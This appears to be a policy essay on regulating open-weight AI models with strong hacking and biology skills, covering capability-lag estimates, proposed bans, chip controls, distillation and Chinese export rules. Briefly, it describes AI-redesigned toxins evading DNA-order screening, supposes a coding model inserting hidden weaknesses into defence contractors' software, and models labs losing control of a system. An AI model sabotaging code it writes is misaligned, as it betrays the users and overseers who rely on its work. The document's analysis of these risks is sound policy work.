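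Some biological defences can improve as quickly as software. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA use software to check orders for possible dangers. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that these programs missed many of them. They told the suppliers privately before publishing, as security researchers do with software flaws, and the improved programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The case shows that screening can improve within months. But the 3 per cent or so that they still missed may matter more in biology than in software, and not every supplier checks its orders.

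In the signal detection calculation, these differences change how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed danger could kill millions and the repair takes a year, a regulator should restrict a model on weaker evidence than it would need in computer security. The evidence on biology is weaker, because hardly anyone can run a realistic test and nobody wants to learn from an attack. So a regulator could reasonably accept GLM-5.3's hacking skills and still object to Z.ai publishing the model because of its abilities in biology.

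Because a model's weights are in practice released as a whole, hospital security staff who download the model to check their software also receive whatever it learned about biological viruses, and so does everybody else. Developers can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by leaving the most dangerous biology out of the training data. A model that was good at repairing software but poor at virology would give defenders most of what they have gained from GLM-5.3 and add much less to the risk of biological harm, which takes longest to repair.

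## Whether restrictions can be enforced and what time they buy

A laboratory that keeps a dangerous model private protects people only until somebody else publishes an equally capable one. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking skills. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

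### How AISI measures the lag

AISI gives open and closed models the same tasks, looks for a closed model that did about as well as an open one, and counts the months between their release dates. One set of tests has 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that call for a security specialist with ten years' experience. In another test, the model has to break into a simulated company network of about 20 computers by completing 32 steps in order. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

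| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Simulated network | None (it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025) | More than 7 months |

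The range of four to seven months applies to GLM-5.2, the best open model AISI had tested. DeepSeek's model was further behind on the network. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks, and because a model may stall there through poor long-term planning rather than poor hacking skills. The method is also coarse because leading closed models come out every few months, so a small change in an open model's score can change its estimated lag from seven months to four.

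A four-month lag leaves open models slightly weaker than closed ones when closed models are improving slowly, but much weaker after a sudden advance. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. GLM-5.3 soon came close to doing so.

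The lag also does not account for price. At the developers' advertised rates, one attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. At that price, a model that usually fails can still be useful, as long as nobody notices the failures. AISI's simulation has no staff watching for intruders, but real companies do, so they are harder to attack repeatedly.

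### What defenders can do in that time

If open models catch up after four months, or about 120 days, and a flaw takes the customary 90 days to repair, only about 30 days are left for someone to find and report the flaw and for users to install the update. A six-month lag would leave about 90 days, three times as long, and a seven-month lag about 120.

For many organisations, installing updates is the slow part. Suppose a hospital group has 200 systems and can safely update ten a week. In four months, or about 17 weeks, it would update 170 and leave 30 exposed. In seven months it could finish. With only four months, it could still reduce the danger a good deal by starting with the systems that strangers can reach over the internet.

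These calculations hold only if defenders can use the best closed model from the day its developer announces it. Anthropic's first Project Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for almost five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but partners that joined in June had it for less than three, and most other defenders had no access.

### Whom a ban would bind

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later. The US and British governments tested it together and judged it about six months behind American models in hacking, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. It was still good and cheap enough to alarm Washington.

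Officials had been considering restrictions on Chinese open models for a year. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence. Others proposed an official warning about the laboratories or new supply-chain rules. Colleagues who feared that restrictions would harm innovation stopped all these plans, but some of these opponents had left by July, and Kimi K3 revived the idea of a ban.

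A ban on American companies using Chinese models would apply to Airbnb, which has a chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen, but as Anthropic has pointed out, it would not stop criminals. Officials would struggle to enforce a ban even among law-abiding firms. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* calls enforcement nearly impossible, since anyone can download the weights and run them privately. A company could also fine-tune a Chinese model and sell it under another name, and its customers might never find out.

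A ban could protect some users from the model itself. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton worried that defence contractors write software with tools from Cursor, whose coding agent is based on the Chinese model Kimi. A rule covering only defence contractors would reduce the risk of such a model inserting hidden weaknesses into their software. It would also be easier to enforce than a national ban, because the government already inspects what these companies deliver.

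A national ban would also harm defenders. Uren (2026) opposes one in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, partly because Hugging Face had just used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after closed models refused to help. MacCarthy (2026) would instead require Chinese models to undergo the same safety tests as any others, as he
 argues in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. American law could make a host or distributor wait for the results, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights in China.

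### Chips and distillation

Chip controls restrict the training of new models. Training a leading model takes a great many advanced chips, and China makes few, so Anthropic considers keeping American chips out of China the most direct way to hold Chinese laboratories back. The controls also affect models that a government trains in secret, but not models that laboratories have already published. A shortage of chips delays the next model without making it safer.

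Chinese companies have found ways around the controls, such as renting computing power abroad. Quartz (2026) reports that their subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia may also have acquired Nvidia's best processors without the required licences. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued a rule against remote access through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that sell "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The rule took effect on 19 November, so nobody yet knows whether it will lengthen the lag.

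Chip controls can slow Chinese laboratories down, but they may also encourage them to release their models openly. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese start-ups have too few chips to serve all their users while training their next models. Publishing the weights helps a company in that position because users then run the model on their own machines.

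Distillation partly makes up for a laboratory's shortage of chips, because copying a finished model's answers takes much less computing power than training from scratch. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model in this way. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), officials accepted small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal part of AI development but treated copying through fraudulent accounts as theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened the worst offenders with sanctions and Entity List designations.

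Distillation probably explains only part of Kimi K3's success. Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot announced K3, although the company could have used older Claude models for longer. Uren quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who would gain from blaming distillation, as saying that it could not explain away K3's performance. If he is right, closing fraudulent accounts would slow Chinese laboratories somewhat but not stop them. The accounts are also hard to spot, because a distiller's questions can look like any other customer's, especially when they are spread across thousands of accounts.

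### Licences for weights, duties for hosts

In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on certain closed model weights but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, excluded models whose weights are public. The exclusion made sense for copies already online, which a licence cannot retrieve, but it also let developers avoid the rule by publishing their weights. The Trump administration later declined to enforce the rule.

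A government could instead require a licence before publication. It could enforce this against its own developers, who have offices, bank accounts and reputations to lose. According to Just Security, however, developers would have to check everyone who wanted a copy, which would destroy open access, and the controls would do little about domestic misuse. Licensing also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and that any licensing system should protect free speech in case they do.

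People who doubt that such controls can last often cite encryption software, which the US government tried to keep from foreigners in the 1990s. Opponents printed the code in a book and exported the book. The weights of Kimi K3 are too large to print, but people can share them over a file-sharing network. The comparison is a good guide to what happens after publication but is less useful beforehand, because a few people could write encryption software at home, while only a handful of companies can train a leading model.

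Once a model has been published, rules for hosting companies have a better chance of curbing misuse. One abandoned American plan was an executive order that would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act. A host can check who its customers are and close the account of anyone using a model to attack a hospital.

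Duties on hosts work only if attackers need a host. Kimi K3 is so large that most people have to rent it. But GLM-5.3 is only about a ninth of the size, and a well-funded gang could buy suitable servers or break into somebody else's. Gangs could also use a host in a country without such rules. The duties would therefore mostly stop amateurs, and fewer of them as small models improve. They would also take away some of the privacy that makes open models valuable to dissidents.

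### What Beijing wants

The Chinese government could stop most of the leading open releases, because most of the companies that make them are Chinese, but it has allowed them so far. Webster thinks the government wants both development and security and has not decided how to balance them. Some listeners concluded that China had settled the matter when Xi Jinping, in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, called for the world to "encourage open source and openness". Webster disagrees, because Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. China's rules on generative AI likewise require equal emphasis on development and security.

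Open release has served China well by putting Chinese models into products around the world, winning attention and investment for start-ups, and undercutting expensive American services. Webster thinks officials are unlikely to restrict it for the reason many foreigners expect, which is that dissidents could use open models against the Communist Party. He argues that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and that anyone who tried to reach a large audience would have to pass identity checks and surveillance. He finds it more plausible that officials would act if open models made cyberattacks on China itself too dangerous.

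In October 2026, seven weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one purpose was to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. This fits Webster's prediction. But GLM-5.3 cannot be the whole explanation, because officials had already discussed restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by July. Competition with the United States was another motive.

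The draft is milder than a ban on open weights. It exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for exports of open-source technology. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from Chinese state media, lists outright prohibitions only for narrower categories, such as the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Still, even a simplified licence would give officials a chance to stop a release. The consultation ran until 15 November. The effect on open models will depend on how officials apply the final rules.

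### Countries that rely on other people's models

The United States applied export controls to a closed model before it applied them to any open one. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) adds that a US official confirmed the letter. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

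The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised companies that using software remotely was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic said these were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* dates the end of the order to 30 June.

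The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's older models kept working, so it probably did little direct harm. But it showed other governments that Washington could cut them off in an evening and would reconnect American defenders first. ORF Middle East observes that even without a government order, foreign institutions cannot make a private American company grant the access that their regulators think their financial systems need. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI exposes a country's economy and politics, as well as its technology, to decisions made elsewhere.

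Open weights insure against such an order, since a downloaded copy keeps working after it. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index by Vivek Chilukuri, Ruby Scanlon and a co-author that covers 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are building language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 23 use an existing open-weight model for at least some of the work.

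A government that builds on a foreign open model still depends on foreigners for the next version. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that if Europeans adopt Chinese open models uncritically, they will replace one dependency with another. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) compares China's strategy to Huawei's in telecoms, where a company gives something away and earns money and influence from everything around it. If China stopped releasing open models, a country whose best model was six months behind would be 18 months behind a year later, unless it could improve the model on its own.

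*A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, connects the Chinese draft to this problem and treats the draft as a sign that China may be moving away from its long-standing support for open models. A country that had chosen Chinese weights because American services could be cut off might then find both supplies uncertain. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) recommends that countries widen their choices instead of trying to make everything at home. That could mean keeping copies of several open models, enough chips to run them and staff who can adapt them, while still buying the best closed services.

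These countries have precautionary reasons of their own to oppose American restrictions. A delay that gives American hospitals time to repair their software may leave a hospital in Kenya with neither the model nor the repairs. A country could more easily support restrictions on publication if its defenders also received early access to the model, with a guarantee that the US government would not withdraw that access during a dispute.

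### When only the careful obey

Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) summarises David Sacks's argument that Americans are creating approval requirements that Beijing will never follow. If he is right, careful developers will lose customers without preventing the danger.

If five laboratories have built equally dangerous models and four keep theirs private, the fifth can still give everyone the capability by publishing its own. The other four have then at most delayed its spread. A developer that withholds a model no more capable than those already online only avoids adding slightly to the overall trend. Restraint matters most for the leading laboratories, because nobody else can yet supply what they withhold.

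The value of a delay depends on how defenders use it. Suppose that attackers using a model with a new hacking capability would do 10 units of harm in the first month if defenders had no head start, and that the monthly harm falls by 1 for each month defenders have used the model for repairs. If both sides get the model at the same time, the total harm is 10 + 9 + … + 1, or 55. If defenders get it four months earlier, the monthly harm starts at 6 and the total is 21. A seven-month head start reduces the total to 6. But if only a few defenders have early access, and repairs proceed at a quarter of the normal speed until the model is published, a four-month head start reduces the total only to 45.

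These invented figures don't suit biology, where defences can take years. A four-month delay there mostly postpones the harm. Withholding does lasting good only if other developers also withhold or governments use the time to prepare.

Unlike with publication, each laboratory that takes more care to prevent accidents reduces the total danger whatever the others do. Suppose five laboratories each have a 2 per cent chance a year of losing control of a system and causing serious damage. The chance of at least one accident in a year is about 9.6 per cent. If three laboratories halve their risk and two do nothing, it falls to 6.8 per cent. Sacks's objection is therefore much weaker against rules for testing and containing models inside a laboratory, unless the careless laboratories respond by taking greater risks or overtaking the careful ones.

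His objection also assumes that those who are careless now will remain so. Lawfare rejects both the belief that the United States can stay ahead by denying its models to rivals and the belief that it cannot regulate because China will not. China's October draft is evidence against the second belief, since Beijing has begun to develop its own controls. Z.ai had already held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks on safety grounds. In September the two governments also set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither commits them to withhold anything, and China's controls may end up protecting its industry more than the public. But a country that fears attacks on its own hospitals and power stations has a reason to restrict the most dangerous models even if its rival does not ask it to.
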